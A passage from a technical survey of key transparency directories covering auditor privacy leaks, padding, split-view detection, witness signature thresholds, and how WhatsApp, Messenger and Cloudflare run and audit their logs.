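Suppose that three people join in one epoch and five replace their keys, two of them reaching version 2 or 4. The "all" tree gains eight keys, a marker for each of the three new people, since version 1 is also a power of two, and two more markers. That makes 13 entries. The "old" tree gains five. The auditor concludes that five people replaced their keys and that the other eight entries are new people's keys and markers. Since each new person accounts for two entries and each marker for one, between two and four people joined. (The published formula appears to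 leave out the markers for version 1. Counting them changes the second number, but the auditor still learns only two totals.)

Dave's attack no longer works because Bob's next key goes to a position that Dave cannot compute. When a neighbouring hash changes, Dave learns only that somebody's entry arrived there. McMillion describes the same property in the IETF design, where someone who has lost access to a label cannot learn whether its value has changed since.

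People who still have access learn more. Alice receives the version number along with Bob's key, so she can tell how many keys he has had. If she looks him up again a year later, she can count the changes in between. In Parakeet, she also needs the insertion epoch to recompute the leaf, so she learns when Bob got his current key.

### What an auditor learns

According to McMillion, an auditor in the IETF design learns the total number of changes, their order and roughly when each one happened, but no labels or values. It cannot tell a new label from an update, or a real change from a fake one the operator added as padding. A SEEMless auditor learns more, because SEEMless has a separate "old" tree that grows only when someone replaces a key.

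Counts and times can still be revealing. *DP-Sync* (2021), a paper on encrypted databases, defines an update pattern as a list of update times, each paired with the number of records added. A company's directory might have the pattern (9:00, 5), (10:00, 9), (11:00, 31), (12:00, 6). An auditor could infer when the working day starts, and might also suspect that the company discovered a break-in around eleven and told its staff to replace their keys.

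An auditor can infer much more if it can link the versions of one label. *Proton Key Transparency Whitepaper* (Göbel and Huigens, 2024) describes the directory of Proton, an encrypted email company. The directory gives each address its own subtree and adds every new revision of the address's keys there. Proton may delete a revision 90 days after a newer one replaces it, and outside auditors check that it follows this rule. To do so, they have to know which revisions belong to the same masked address, so they can also see how often and when that address changed its keys.

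This allows an auditor to find Bob without breaking any cryptography. Suppose that a directory with linked versions has 10,000 addresses, 100 of which change their keys each day, and that the auditor happens to know three dates on which Bob set up a new device:

- On the first date, 100 masked addresses change, and one of them is Bob's.
- On the second date, about one of the other 99 changes again by chance, which leaves about two candidates.
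- On the third date, the chance that a wrong candidate is still on the list is about 1%.

The auditor then has Bob's masked address and can see all his other key changes, past and future. If each version is stored at an unrelated position, the three lists share no entries and knowing the dates does not narrow them down.

Deletion can reveal which versions belong to the same person, even in a design that hides the connection. McMillion notes that when a person asks a company to erase their data, the company can immediately remove all of that person's masked labels from the latest prefix tree. The auditor sees which leaves disappear. If Bob is the only person erased in a batch and seven leaves disappear, the auditor can infer that they probably all belonged to one person. If it also recorded when those leaves were added, it can reconstruct when that person changed keys. The operator can avoid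 this by erasing several people's entries together or by spreading out the removals.

### Padding

An operator can hide the number of real changes by adding fake entries. A fake entry consists of the VRF output for an invented label and a commitment to random data, so an auditor cannot tell it from a real one. Chase and colleagues mention in a footnote that adding fake entries until every update has the same size would hide even the two numbers that SEEMless leaks. McMillion describes adding enough fake entries to keep the insertion rate constant.

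The next table shows this for the company directory, with hourly epochs and 12 entries in each.

| Epoch | New real changes | Real entries added | Fake entries added | Real changes still waiting | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| 10:00 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| 11:00 | 31 | 12 | 0 | 19 | 12 |
| 12:00 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 13 | 12 |
| 13:00 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
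| 14:00 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |

The auditor sees the same number of updates every hour, so it cannot detect the burst of key changes at eleven. But some of the people who changed their keys at eleven had to wait until one o'clock for their new keys to appear in the log. If they changed keys because of a break-in, their contacts kept encrypting to the compromised keys for those two hours.

The operator could instead enlarge the eleven o'clock batch to 31, but this would show the auditor the burst and its size. The operator could compromise by allowing only batch sizes that are multiples of 12. The batch would then have 36 entries, five of them fake, and the auditor would learn only that there were between 25 and 36 real changes. CONIKS could have issued temporary bindings for keys waiting to be added, but McMillion's design has none, so a new key has to be in the log before anyone can use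 it.

Larger batches overflow less often, but most of their entries are fake. The next table assumes that real changes arrive independently, at a steady average of four an hour.

| Entries per hourly batch | Share of fakes | An overflow occurs about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 2 days |
| 10 | 60% | 15 days |
| 12 | 67% | 5 months |
| 16 | 75% | 100 years |

Real changes are rarely this steady. If the same 96 changes a day all fall within eight working hours, they average 12 an hour, and batches of 12 overflow in about four working hours out of ten. Batches of about 25 would overflow only once in 3,000 working hours, but 84% of all entries would then be fake. Even these batches would be too small to absorb a burst like the one at eleven, which the operator most wants to hide.

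An operator can also add random noise to the size of each batch. *DP-Sync* uses differential privacy, in which the noise is large enough that adding or removing any one record hardly changes the probability of what an observer sees. This protects individual events well, but a burst of 31 would probably still stand out unless the operator added much more noise.

### What padding costs

A small log needs little storage. Hourly batches of 25 entries add up to 219,000 entries a year. At about 0.9 kB each, roughly what Parakeet's directory uses per user, they take about 200 MB.

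Padding would take much more storage and bandwidth at a large service. If WhatsApp padded its log to twice its average rate, the first-year storage that Malvai and colleagues estimated for SEEMless would rise from 27 TB to about 54 TB. The auditor's download would double too, from the earlier estimate of about 11 GB a day for Parakeet. In SEEMless, the operator would also have to pad both trees, because an auditor can count the entries in each.

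McMillion expects that fake entries added as padding may make up a substantial portion of a log, which makes it more important to delete old data. Nobody looks up the fake entries, so an operator might be tempted to delete them early, but an auditor would then know which entries were fake. Fake entries therefore have to stay as long as real ones and be deleted in the same way.

An intruder who steals the VRF key can also defeat the padding. After using the key to find the real entries, the intruder knows the rest are fake and can see the true update pattern.

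To choose a batch size, an operator needs to know how the number of real changes varies. No measurement of this for a deployed key directory appears to be public. Malvai and colleagues estimated that WhatsApp has about ten million key changes a day, based on the app's average of 0.66 billion downloads a year and an assumed three devices per user. The estimate is an average, so it does not show daily peaks or what happens when a new version of the app makes many phones register again. Operators can see this variation in their own records, and the auditor of any directory without padding can see it too.

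### Proofs and answers that reveal too much

An outsider can estimate the size of a directory from the length of its proofs. In a CONIKS tree with N entries, the path in a lookup proof has on average about log2(N) + 1.3 hashes. A single path gives only a rough estimate, because lengths typically vary by about two hashes in either direction. Averaging the path lengths from 100 lookups of unrelated names gives the number of entries to within about 15%.

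Fake entries inflate this number, so the directory exposes only an upper bound on its users, as Melara and colleagues put it. McMillion suggests adding many fake entries when the log starts. For example, an operator with one million users could begin with 15 million fakes. If its real users then doubled, the total would rise from 16 to 17 million, and the average path would grow by less than a tenth of a hash. Without the fakes, the path would grow by a whole hash, which a competitor could measure.

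The proofs a phone receives when it monitors its own entry also show how busy the directory is. CONIKS sends only the hashes that have changed, so a phone that receives 21 an hour can infer about two million changes, while 11 would suggest about two thousand. Batches of constant size hide this too.

Encryption hides the contents of an answer but usually not its length. In SEEMless, the answer to Bob's request for his key history grows with the number of keys he has had, so someone watching his network connection, such as the owner of the Wi-Fi network, could estimate this number. The operator can prevent this by padding all answers to the same length.

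A correct answer to a lookup can reveal more than a key. Göbel and Huigens distinguish addresses that have never been in Proton's directory from those that Proton or a customer has since disabled, for example because an employee left. The two cases produce different proofs, so a person looking up a former colleague's address may learn that it once existed. Each lookup also returns a proof about the domain's catch-all address, which receives mail sent to addresses that do not exist, so anyone who looks up a name at a company's domain can tell whether the company has set up a catch-all.

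### Who asks, and when

The operator sees every query, so it knows whom Alice looks up even if the log hides this from everyone else. Melara and colleagues suggest that her phone could send each lookup through another messaging company, chosen at random. No single company would then see all her contacts, though several could combine their records. Alice could also use Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, but if only a few people did so, the operator could easily pick them out. A mix network run by all the companies would hide more, though Melara and colleagues thought it would probably make the system harder to deploy.

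McMillion describes a way for Bob's phone to check Alice's key without contacting the log. Alice's phone looks up her own label and puts the answer, with its proofs, inside the encrypted message to Bob. The operator therefore does not learn from a lookup that Alice messaged Bob. Alice's phone should also send any later monitoring proofs Bob needs, since his phone would otherwise have to request them over an anonymous channel.

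In one mode of the IETF design, which works without an outside auditor, anyone who looks up a very recent key must check later that it is still in the log. These checks show the operator who is still interested in that key. McMillion requires the operator to allow the checks even after it has withdrawn a person's right to look up the label.

A company can also hire an outside manager to store and run the log. According to McMillion, the manager generally learns everything the company would know, including the labels and values in readable form and how often people look up each label. This can reduce the need to trust the messaging company, but it gives up most of the privacy that an auditor would preserve.

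If an operator publishes a root only when something has changed, a witness that receives only roots can still see when people are working. The operator can prevent this by publishing on a fixed schedule, even when there are no real changes, though a late root may still reveal a fault.

An auditor can date a change only to the interval between two roots, so with hourly epochs it learns only the hour. In McMillion's design, the log adds new values immediately, so the auditor can date changes more precisely unless the operator pads them or delays them to add in batches. Sending the data to the auditor later does not hide the timing, because each log entry includes a timestamp.

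## Catching an operator that shows different logs to different observers

Hiding most of a directory from each outsider protects the people in it, but it also makes it easier for the operator to show different people different versions of the log, which is called a split view. Anyone can download a public certificate log and compare copies, but in a private directory, Alice sees one entry under one root and cannot easily find out whether Bob sees the same root.

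### Two logs that both pass every check

Suppose the operator builds the four-user CONIKS tree twice. In log A, Bob's leaf commits to his true key, and the root is R. In log B, his leaf commits to a false key, which changes the hashes above it and gives a different root, R*. The operator signs both roots, then shows A to Bob and B to Alice.

Alice's phone checks the proof of Bob's index, the commitment, the path and the signature, and they all match R*. Bob's phone finds his true key under R. Bob has only one possible position in each tree, but the operator keeps two trees. An auditor that receives every change to log A finds no fault in it and never learns that log B exists. The attack can be detected only by comparing R with R*.

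The operator cannot merge the two logs later. The chain of signed roots prevents this in CONIKS, and consistency proofs prevent it in other logs. If the operator gives Alice an eight-entry log with a false d2, her phone stores the root R8* instead of R8. When the log reaches 16 entries, its root is H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right), where "left" is the root of the first eight entries and can be R8 or R8*, but not both. To return Alice to the real log, the operator would have to prove that the new root extends R8*, which would require finding two inputs with the same hash.

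Once the operator has shown Alice a separate log with a false key for Bob, it has to sign two roots in every epoch, add everyone's new keys to both logs and remember which log each phone has seen. Even if it restores Bob's true key in Alice's log after a week, her log will still differ from his, so comparing their roots once, even months later, is enough to expose the attack. This depends on the phones keeping the last root they saw. If Alice reinstalls the app and loses hers, the operator can move her back to the real log unnoticed.

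The operator could also stop showing Alice new roots, leaving her with an old version of the real log in which a key that Bob has since replaced still looks current. Her root would not contradict anyone else's, so phones have to reject answers that are too old. In McMillion and Linker's protocol, the log's configuration sets how far the latest entry may lag behind the phone's clock.

### The odds of detection

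In CONIKS, a phone asks randomly chosen auditors which root its operator showed them. Melara and colleagues calculate how likely this is to expose a split view. Their calculation assumes that the operator shows log A to a fraction f of the auditors and log B to the rest, and that Alice's and Bob's phones each ask k auditors.

- Bob's phone misses the attack if every auditor it asks has seen log A, which has probability f^k.
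- Alice's phone misses it if every auditor it asks has seen log B, which has probability (1 − f)^k.
- Both miss it with probability (f(1 − f))^k.

The operator does best with f = 1/2, where the probability that both phones miss the attack is (1/4)^k. With five checks each, that is 1 in 1,024, so at least one phone detects the attack 99.9% of the time. If the operator shows log B only to Alice, the first auditor she asks exposes the attack.

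Because the logs can never merge, later checks can also catch the attack. If each phone asks one random auditor every hour, the probability that both miss the attack is 25% in the first hour and about 4 in 10^15 over a whole day. The operator may still have read a few hours of messages before a phone detects the attack.

Some auditors may collude with the operator and confirm whatever root each phone already has. If a share p of auditors colludes and the operator splits the honest ones evenly between the two views, each check misses the attack with probability (1 + p)/2. The table gives the chance that at least one of the two phones detects the split view.

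| Colluding auditors | 1 check each | 5 checks each | 10 checks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 70% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 44% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 40% | 64% |

These figures assume that there are many auditors, that the operator cannot predict which ones a phone will ask, and that it cannot block the requests. Melara and colleagues considered large-scale collusion unlikely because messaging companies have different business models and work under different laws. But the companies did not audit one another as planned. With a single auditor, catching the operator depends entirely on whether that auditor is honest.

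### Comparing roots without an outside party

McMillion describes three ways to run a log. In third-party auditing and third-party management, an outside organisation signs the log's roots. In contact monitoring, the operator runs the log alone, so phones must regularly check for split views, either by comparing roots with each other or by querying the log anonymously.

Two phones can compare roots by scanning a QR code. They may have last contacted the log at different times, so McMillion and Linker have them compare short lists of roots, taken at the most recent distinguished log entries. Each list should contain two to ten roots. If Alice has (r1, r2, r3) and Bob has (r2, r3, r4), the lists overlap correctly. If Bob has (r1, r2\*, r3\*), the comparison fails even though both lists start with r1. A split that began after r3 goes undetected until there is another distinguished entry to compare.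 The roots alone can reveal a split view, but the phones have to exchange the operator's signed answers to prove it to others.

Comparing roots works only if the comparisons connect all users, directly or through others. If two groups never compare roots, the operator can show each group a different log without being caught. Malvai and colleagues doubt that billions of phones with limited batteries and intermittent connections would form such a network, and they warn that an attacker could isolate a particular user.

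The comparison also fails if the operator can alter it. If Alice sends her root inside a message encrypted with a false key for Bob, the operator can decrypt the message and replace the root with the one Bob expects. Alice has Carol's true key, so the operator cannot do this to her messages to Carol, and Carol will notice the difference unless the operator shows her the same log as Alice. Exchanging root hashes inside ordinary messages, as Apple's system does, is therefore more useful to people who write to several contacts.

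With anonymous queries, Alice's phone requests the latest roots without logging in and compares them with those it received under her name. If Alice is the only person on log B, the operator will probably answer with log A, and her phone will see the mismatch. If it answers with log B, everyone else who asks anonymously will see a mismatch. The operator's best chance is to split users evenly between the logs, but it still guesses wrong half the time, so the chance that 20 queries all miss the split is about one in a million. The operator needs to offer only the roots anonymously, and can still require people to log in before looking up a key.

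The method fails if the operator can tell who is asking. If Alice is the only user who connects through Tor, or if her anonymous request always arrives a second after she logs in, the operator can give her the root she expects.

### Auditors and managers

In third-party auditing, which Cloudflare does for WhatsApp, Alice's phone requires the auditor's signature as well as the operator's. The phone needs the auditor's public key but never contacts the auditor. The operator cannot maintain a second log unless the auditor signs that one too.

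Because the auditor's signature may lag behind the latest root, the operator can briefly show Alice entries that nobody else sees. Her phone will detect this when the next audited root doesn't extend the one it stored, unless it has lost the stored root by then. McMillion therefore advises operators to set the maximum lag much shorter than the usual time between such losses. For web pages, which often keep no data between visits, he recommends a third-party manager instead.

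A manager stores the log and signs its roots, while the operator signs each new value together with its label and version. Alice's phone requires both signatures. If the operator signs a false key for Bob, an honest manager adds it to the one log that everyone sees, where Bob's phone finds it. A dishonest manager can't invent a key for Bob without the operator's signature. The manager could still show people different logs, so McMillion requires the operator to watch for this. The operator must also never sign two values for the same version of a label.

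### Why a majority has to sign

Several organisations can share the auditor's or manager's role, with a signature valid only if enough of them take part. McMillion requires at least a majority, because two smaller groups might have no member in common.

Suppose there are six signers and a log needs signatures from any three. The operator shows log A to the first three and log B to the other three. All six are honest and each sees a log that only grows, so they sign, and the operator has valid signatures on two different logs. If the log needs four signatures instead, the two groups must share at least two signers. An honest signer never signs two conflicting logs, so the operator succeeds only if all the shared signers are dishonest.

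Any two groups of t signers out of n share at least 2t − n members. Requiring t signatures therefore prevents a split view if at most 2t − n − 1 signers are dishonest, and the log can keep working with up to n − t signers offline.

| Signers | Signatures required | Smallest overlap | Dishonest signers tolerated | Signers that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0 | a split is possible even if all are honest | 3 |
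| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Requiring signatures from a bare majority stops an operator from getting two conflicting roots signed if every signer is honest. With an odd number of signers, though, two majorities may share only one signer, and if that signer is dishonest, it can sign both roots. Signers could prevent this by comparing roots with each other before they sign. Otherwise, the threshold has to be higher than a bare majority.

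### Parakeet's agreement protocol

Parakeet, by Malvai and colleagues, sets its signature threshold so that the log tolerates as many dishonest witnesses as absent ones. It has 3f + 1 witnesses, of which at most f may be dishonest, and requires 2f + 1 signatures. With four witnesses, f is 1 and three must sign; with ten, f is 3 and seven must sign.

In each epoch:

1. The operator sends every witness the new root, the epoch number and a proof that it updated the tree correctly, all under its own signature.
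2. Each witness checks that the epoch number is one higher than the last and that the proof is valid, then countersigns.
3. The operator collects 2f + 1 countersignatures into a certificate, which it sends to users with its answers.

Suppose there are four witnesses, at most one of them dishonest, and a certificate needs three signatures. If two different roots both received certificates for the same epoch, at least two witnesses would have signed both. At least one of those two would be honest, but an honest witness never signs two different roots for the same epoch, so this cannot happen. With two dishonest witnesses the attack works, because they can sign both roots while each of the honest ones signs a different root.

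The witnesses don't need to communicate with each other, and messages may arrive late or out of order. Earlier designs relied on a blockchain or assumed that the servers needed to run a consensus protocol, in which they exchange messages until they all agree on one value. Malvai and colleagues point out that confirming an update on Bitcoin takes tens of minutes. Parakeet needs neither a blockchain nor consensus because only the operator proposes roots. If a dishonest operator sends one root to two witnesses and a different one to the other two, neither root gets the three signatures it needs. The log then stops, but an honest operator never causes this.

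They describe two optional additions. In the first, each witness includes its local time in its signature, and a phone can take the median of 2f + 1 such times to judge whether the root is recent. Up to f dishonest clocks cannot move the median outside the range of the honest ones. The second helps a user whose new key the operator refuses to file. The user sends the update to the witnesses, which pass it on and then refuse to sign new roots until the operator includes it. Once f + 1 honest witnesses have the request, the operator can block that user only by stopping the whole log. But the request reveals the user's identifier and key to the witnesses, which would otherwise never receive them.

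### What a witness sees and cannot check

Parakeet's witnesses audit the log, but its argument that observers agree on one root per epoch relies only on honest witnesses never signing two different roots for the same epoch. The argument would therefore also hold for witnesses that see much less.

In an example from the specification *tlog cosignature*, a witness countersigns a log's name, its number of entries (20,852,163) and a 32-byte root. Under the related specification *tlog witness*, the log sends the witness only the new root and a consistency proof, and the witness returns a timestamped signature. Before trusting an inclusion proof, a user's software checks that enough witnesses have signed the root, which it can do offline.

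At that size, a consistency proof takes at most about 26 hashes, or 0.8 kB, however many entries are new, whereas the earlier estimate for an auditor at WhatsApp's scale was about 11 GB a day. In Parakeet's tests, countersigning took 0.02 milliseconds, while checking a batch of 1,024 insertions took 69 milliseconds. Far more organisations could therefore run a witness than an auditor.

| Remedy | What it assumes | How a split view comes to light |
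|---|---|---|
| Users compare roots | the comparisons connect all users, and the operator cannot alter them | at a later comparison |
| Anonymous queries | the operator cannot tell who is asking | after a few queries, probably |
| Auditor's signature | the auditor does not sign a second log | the phone rejects the false log once the permitted lag has passed |
| Third-party manager | the operator and the manager do not collude | the phone requires the signatures of both |
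| Group of witnesses | dishonest witnesses are too few to fill the overlap | the phone rejects a root with too few signatures |

A witness receives no masked labels, so someone who steals the operator's VRF key cannot use the witness's records to find names. The witness does learn when the operator publishes roots and how fast the log grows. In a log with one leaf per entry, it can count the entries. In McMillion and Linker's design, the log tree gains one leaf per batch, so the witness can count batches but not the changes in them.

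Some consistency proofs contain the hash of a single entry. In the eight-entry log, the proof from three entries to eight includes h2 and h3, the hashes of d2 and d3. If the entries were readable text, a witness could hash its guesses and look for a match. The entries therefore need random openings even if no outsider ever receives them.

In a directory, a witness cannot detect everything an auditor can. Each leaf of McMillion and Linker's log tree contains the root of a prefix tree. The consistency proof shows that the earlier prefix-tree roots are still in place, but not how one prefix tree turned into the next. The operator could add a false key for Bob at eleven o'clock and remove it at twelve, and every witness would countersign both roots. An auditor that checks the changes would find the false key, and so would Bob's phone if it checked the eleven o'clock tree. If Alice's phone had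 looked up the false key, it would detect the removal through contact monitoring, which requires it to check later that a very recent key is still in the log. In a log that stores the entries themselves in order of arrival, the consistency proof covers every entry, so a witness can confirm that the operator removed nothing.

Witnesses and auditors cannot tell whether an entry is true. They also cannot detect an event the operator never recorded, because there is no entry to check.

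## Key transparency in use at WhatsApp, Messenger and Apple

WhatsApp, Messenger and Apple's iMessage store their users' public keys in a prefix tree under masked labels. They differ in who checks the tree, how soon a new key enters it, and whether a phone runs checks automatically or only when its owner asks.

### From a new phone to a new epoch

Meta, which owns WhatsApp and Messenger, announced WhatsApp's directory in April 2023. The directory covers every account, whichever version of the app the person uses. Meta reported tens of thousands of key changes a minute. Even 20,000 a minute comes to 29 million a day, about three times the estimate by Malvai and colleagues. The directory runs on the open-source library Auditable Key Directory (AKD), which follows SEEMless and borrows ideas from Parakeet.

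According to WhatsApp's *Key Transparency Overview* (2023), a new key for Bob takes this route:

1. Bob installs WhatsApp on a new phone. The app generates a long-term identity key and sends the public half to the server, which files it under his phone number and puts a copy in a publish queue.
2. Every five minutes, a program called the sequencer empties the queue and adds the changes to the tree as one epoch.
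3. The VRF determines where each entry goes. Its input is the phone number, the key's version number and a flag that marks the key as current or retired. As in Parakeet, each replacement key adds two entries.
4. The sequencer produces a proof that the new tree only adds to the old one and uploads it to public storage. It then signs the new root.

*WhatsApp Key Transparency* (Lawlor and Lewi) explains that many servers can read the tree, but only the sequencer can write to it. Each epoch builds on the one before, so two programs adding entries at once could produce conflicting trees. Meta found that a single program handling changes one by one could not keep up, so the sequencer adds them in batches. The interval between batches has since become shorter, and *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Meunier and Lewi) describes a log that publishes every 30 seconds.

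Bob does not have to wait for the epoch to receive messages, because the server can give Alice his new key from its ordinary database before adding it to the log. WhatsApp describes no equivalent of the temporary binding in CONIKS, so in the meantime Alice's phone has no signed promise that the key will appear in the log.

### What Alice's phone checks

Alice's phone checks Bob's key when she opens his contact details or the encryption page of their chat. It sends the server Bob's number and the key it holds for him, along with her own number and key. If a key is still in the queue, the server returns a pending status. Otherwise it returns proofs for both keys and its signature on the root.

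The phone recomputes the root from the proofs, checks the signature with a public key that comes with the app, and compares the keys in the log with those it already has. If they differ, or if an entry is still missing after enough time, the page shows a failure and Alice has to compare codes with Bob by hand. The signature stops an intruder who lacks the signing key from passing off a forged tree, but WhatsApp holds that key and could sign two different trees.

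The check also covers only the latest keys, so an hour-long swap can go undetected. If WhatsApp logs a false key for Bob at 11:00 and restores the real one at 12:00, Alice's check at 11:30 succeeds. Bob's phone looks up his own key only when he opens a contact's page, so it misses the swap if he doesn't open one during that hour.

Bob's key history would expose the swap, as in SEEMless. As of August 2023, WhatsApp's apps could not yet request that history, though the company aimed to add this ability.

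People also have to understand the result. Schinkel, in *Can WhatsApp's New Log Really Protect Chats?*, reports on interviews by researchers at Ruhr University Bochum with 16 German WhatsApp users. Few understood which attack the check addresses. Some found the green badge reassuring, and the same number dismissed it as cosmetic. Several felt less secure afterwards, and one believed chats were unencrypted until someone pressed the button. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these reactions are, but someone who misunderstands the badge may also misunderstand a failed check.

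### Proofs that anyone can download

WhatsApp publishes an audit proof for every epoch. The proof contains masked labels and hashes, including the hashes of the new entries and of the unchanged parts of the tree, but no phone numbers or public keys. Anyone can use it to recompute the old and new roots and confirm that no entry disappeared, and the AKD library includes the code for this. WhatsApp configured the storage to block changes and deletions for five years.

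Few people are likely to do this routinely. Lawlor and Lewi put the proofs at about 200 MB each. With an epoch every five minutes, the proofs total about 58 GB a day, five times the earlier estimate based on Parakeet's figures.

Meta states that the proofs do not reveal any user's patterns of behaviour, which is consistent with the privacy analysis of SEEMless. However, WhatsApp describes no padding entries, so a competitor can count the entries added in each epoch. Because the proofs are public, someone who stole the VRF key could also search them for phone numbers without stealing a copy of the tree.

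When a user deletes their account, WhatsApp overwrites the data behind all their entries with a fixed value called a tombstone and keeps only the hashes. It may also tombstone older keys after a set time if a newer key has replaced them. Phones check that every entry older than a tombstone is also a tombstone, so WhatsApp cannot erase a false key while leaving the key before it readable.

### What Cloudflare signs

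In September 2024, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced that it had begun auditing WhatsApp's directory. In *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, Meunier and Galicer divide the work into a quick check that each epoch is unique and a slower check that the tree changed correctly.

For the quick check, WhatsApp sends Cloudflare the number and root of each new epoch. Cloudflare accepts them only if the number follows the previous one and the root is one it has not seen before. It then signs the epoch number, the root and the time it received them, as specified in Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor*. An honest Cloudflare signs only one root per epoch, so WhatsApp cannot get it to sign two views of the same epoch.

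For the slower check, Cloudflare downloads the audit proof, copies it to its own storage, recomputes the roots and marks the epoch as verified. The signature from the quick check may therefore exist before anyone outside WhatsApp has confirmed that the tree only grew. At that point Cloudflare has checked less than a witness would, because a witness asks for a consistency proof before signing. The slides by Galicer and colleagues describe a later signature, under a separate key, for epochs that have passed the slower check.

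Cloudflare rejects repeated roots, so a small log that publishes on a fixed schedule may need to add a padding entry in any epoch when nothing changed. Without one, the new root would equal the old one if it depends only on the entries. WhatsApp never has this problem because its log changes tens of thousands of times a minute.

Anyone can read the results. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) introduced a public dashboard for the WhatsApp and Messenger logs. For each log, it shows:

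- whether the log is online, starting up or disabled;
- the last epoch that Cloudflare signed;
- the last epoch whose tree it verified, and when;
- a root hash for the directory.

A growing gap between the signed epoch and the verified one means the slower check is falling behind. Readers can check Cloudflare's results on their own computers with its free program, plexi, which verifies the signatures and can repeat the tree check.

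### Limits of the WhatsApp audit

Cloudflare's audit starts at epoch 458,298, when WhatsApp began sharing data. Cloudflare accepted the tree as it stood then, so its signatures don't show whether WhatsApp had removed or replaced entries earlier.

Cloudflare, WhatsApp's auditor, also verifies the tree with Meta's own AKD library. This catches an operator that breaks the rules, but a fault in the library's checking code could mislead both WhatsApp and Cloudflare. Trail of Bits (2026), a security company that audits Signal's directory, wrote its auditor from scratch for this reason.

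An auditor's signature protects Alice only if her phone rejects roots that lack it. Cloudflare says a log can pass the signatures on to its users, but does not say whether WhatsApp's app requires them. If the app accepts unsigned roots, WhatsApp could show Alice a second log that Cloudflare has never seen. Alice could still compare the root with the one on the dashboard, though few users would know how.

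Even if the app does insist on an audit, that audit depends on one company. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit* points out that auditing is concentrated because Cloudflare audits both WhatsApp and Signal. Signal has a second outside auditor, while Meta names only Cloudflare for WhatsApp and Messenger. Galicer and colleagues say there are so few auditors because the technology is new, designs differ between services, and large logs are expensive to check.

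### Stalled epochs and a plan for a corrupted log

The audit has had outages. Galicer and colleagues show one incident in which WhatsApp's epochs stopped advancing and Cloudflare could not sign new ones until the fault was fixed. During a failure to publish, the backlog of key changes grew until the proofs were six times their usual size, which was more than Cloudflare had provisioned for, and verification took longer.

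Resending epochs after a fault is also awkward because Cloudflare's signature includes the time of receipt, so signing the same epoch again would produce a different signature. Meunier and Galicer describe keeping each epoch's first timestamp in its own storage object for a month, in case the log needs to replay a request.

While the log is stalled, people can still exchange messages, but new keys stay in the queue and checks on them return "pending". WhatsApp tells users that this state does not mean anything is wrong. A dishonest operator could use it to hide a false key, at least until the delay exceeds what Alice's phone allows.

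The companies also have a plan for a corrupted log, though they had not needed it when they gave the talk. WhatsApp would restore the directory from backups and restart from the last good state, or from scratch if it had to. Cloudflare would open a new record for the restarted log, and WhatsApp would announce the change and release a new version of the app. Cloudflare's system already lets operators mark a log as disabled if they have lost or corrupted its state.

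Such a restart breaks the chain that the audit depends on. An operator that wanted to remove an entry could claim a fault and start again, but not secretly, because the old log would appear as disabled. If the operator kept the same VRF key, outsiders could also use the stored proofs to look for masked labels missing from the new tree.

### What NCC Group found

Meta hired the security company NCC Group to review the AKD library in August 2023, four months after the announcement. *Auditable Key Directory (AKD) Implementation Review* (Bakos Lang, Doussot and colleagues, 2023) reports that three consultants spent 20 person-days on the review and filed one medium-severity finding, eight low-severity findings and six informational ones. Meta fixed them all, and NCC Group confirmed the fixes in a retest. The review covered release 0.9.0, and the fixes are in release 0.11.0 (Au, Chernyak and colleagues,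 *akd*).

The medium-severity finding concerned a person who changes keys twice in one epoch. If Bob had reinstalled the app twice within five minutes, the library would have given both new keys the same version number, and so the same label and position in the tree. Its insertion routine creates an interior node wherever several new entries share the start of their labels. Bob's two entries would have shared the whole label, so the routine would have created an interior node at their position and dropped both, because neither could go below it. The tree would have held no valid key for Bob, and Alice's check would have failed although nobody had attacked him.

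The corrected library rejects any batch that contains the same label twice. WhatsApp may never have triggered the fault, since it says each leaf contains all of an account's changes since the previous epoch.

Two of the low findings concern protections that the earlier sections relied on:

- The library offered public functions that checked a path through the tree without checking the VRF proof. An app that used them would have accepted an entry at any position, including a false second entry for Bob. Meta replaced them with functions whose names mark them as being for tests only.
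- The function that turns a label into the curve point P could, with negligible probability, return the identity, the point that plays the role of zero. Bakos Lang and colleagues wrote that Γ would then equal the VRF's private key. This seems to be a mistake. Γ is x·P, and any multiple of the identity is again the identity, just as 1^7 is 1 in the small group used earlier. Γ would reveal nothing about x, but anyone could compute the output for that label without the key.

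Three more low-severity findings concerned malformed proofs that could crash the app. For example, the library reserved 32 bytes for a label and stopped the program if it received a longer one. The review also shows that AKD turns labels into curve points by trial and error, a method Goldberg and colleagues advise against for secret inputs.

The consultants concentrated on the cryptography and paid less attention to caching and parallel processing. They did not review any application that uses the library, including WhatsApp, and recommended a further review of that part. The library can only record the keys it receives, so whether a new key for Bob came from Bob depends on how WhatsApp authenticates him.

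NCC Group returned in 2024 to assess parts of the system that stores users' contact lists on WhatsApp's servers. That system also uses an auditable key directory, according to Alimi, Doussot and colleagues (2024).

### Messenger: a key for every device

Meta added key transparency to Messenger's encrypted one-to-one chats in November 2025, using the same library and auditor as WhatsApp. Meta says scale is a harder problem for Messenger because its directory has an entry for every device on which someone has logged in, while WhatsApp's tracks the identity key of each account's primary phone. One person on Messenger can therefore have several keys that change often.

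Messenger publishes an epoch about every two minutes, with hundreds of thousands of new keys in each. At 200,000 keys per epoch, that is 144 million a day, or about a billion a week. The directory already had billions of entries at launch. If its audit proofs are about as large as WhatsApp's were, at 200 MB each, an auditor has to download 144 GB a day.

Meta's engineers shortened the proofs that a phone receives when it looks up a key. These proofs had grown in proportion to the height of the tree, which gets taller as entries accumulate. The new proofs are shorter even when a key has had many versions, though Meta gives no figures for the saving. Drawing on two years of running WhatsApp's log, the engineers also made the system better at surviving temporary outages and recovering after long delays in adding keys.

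Messenger's directory thus has WhatsApp's dependence on a single outside auditor, with more data for that auditor to check.

### Apple's map and its signed promises

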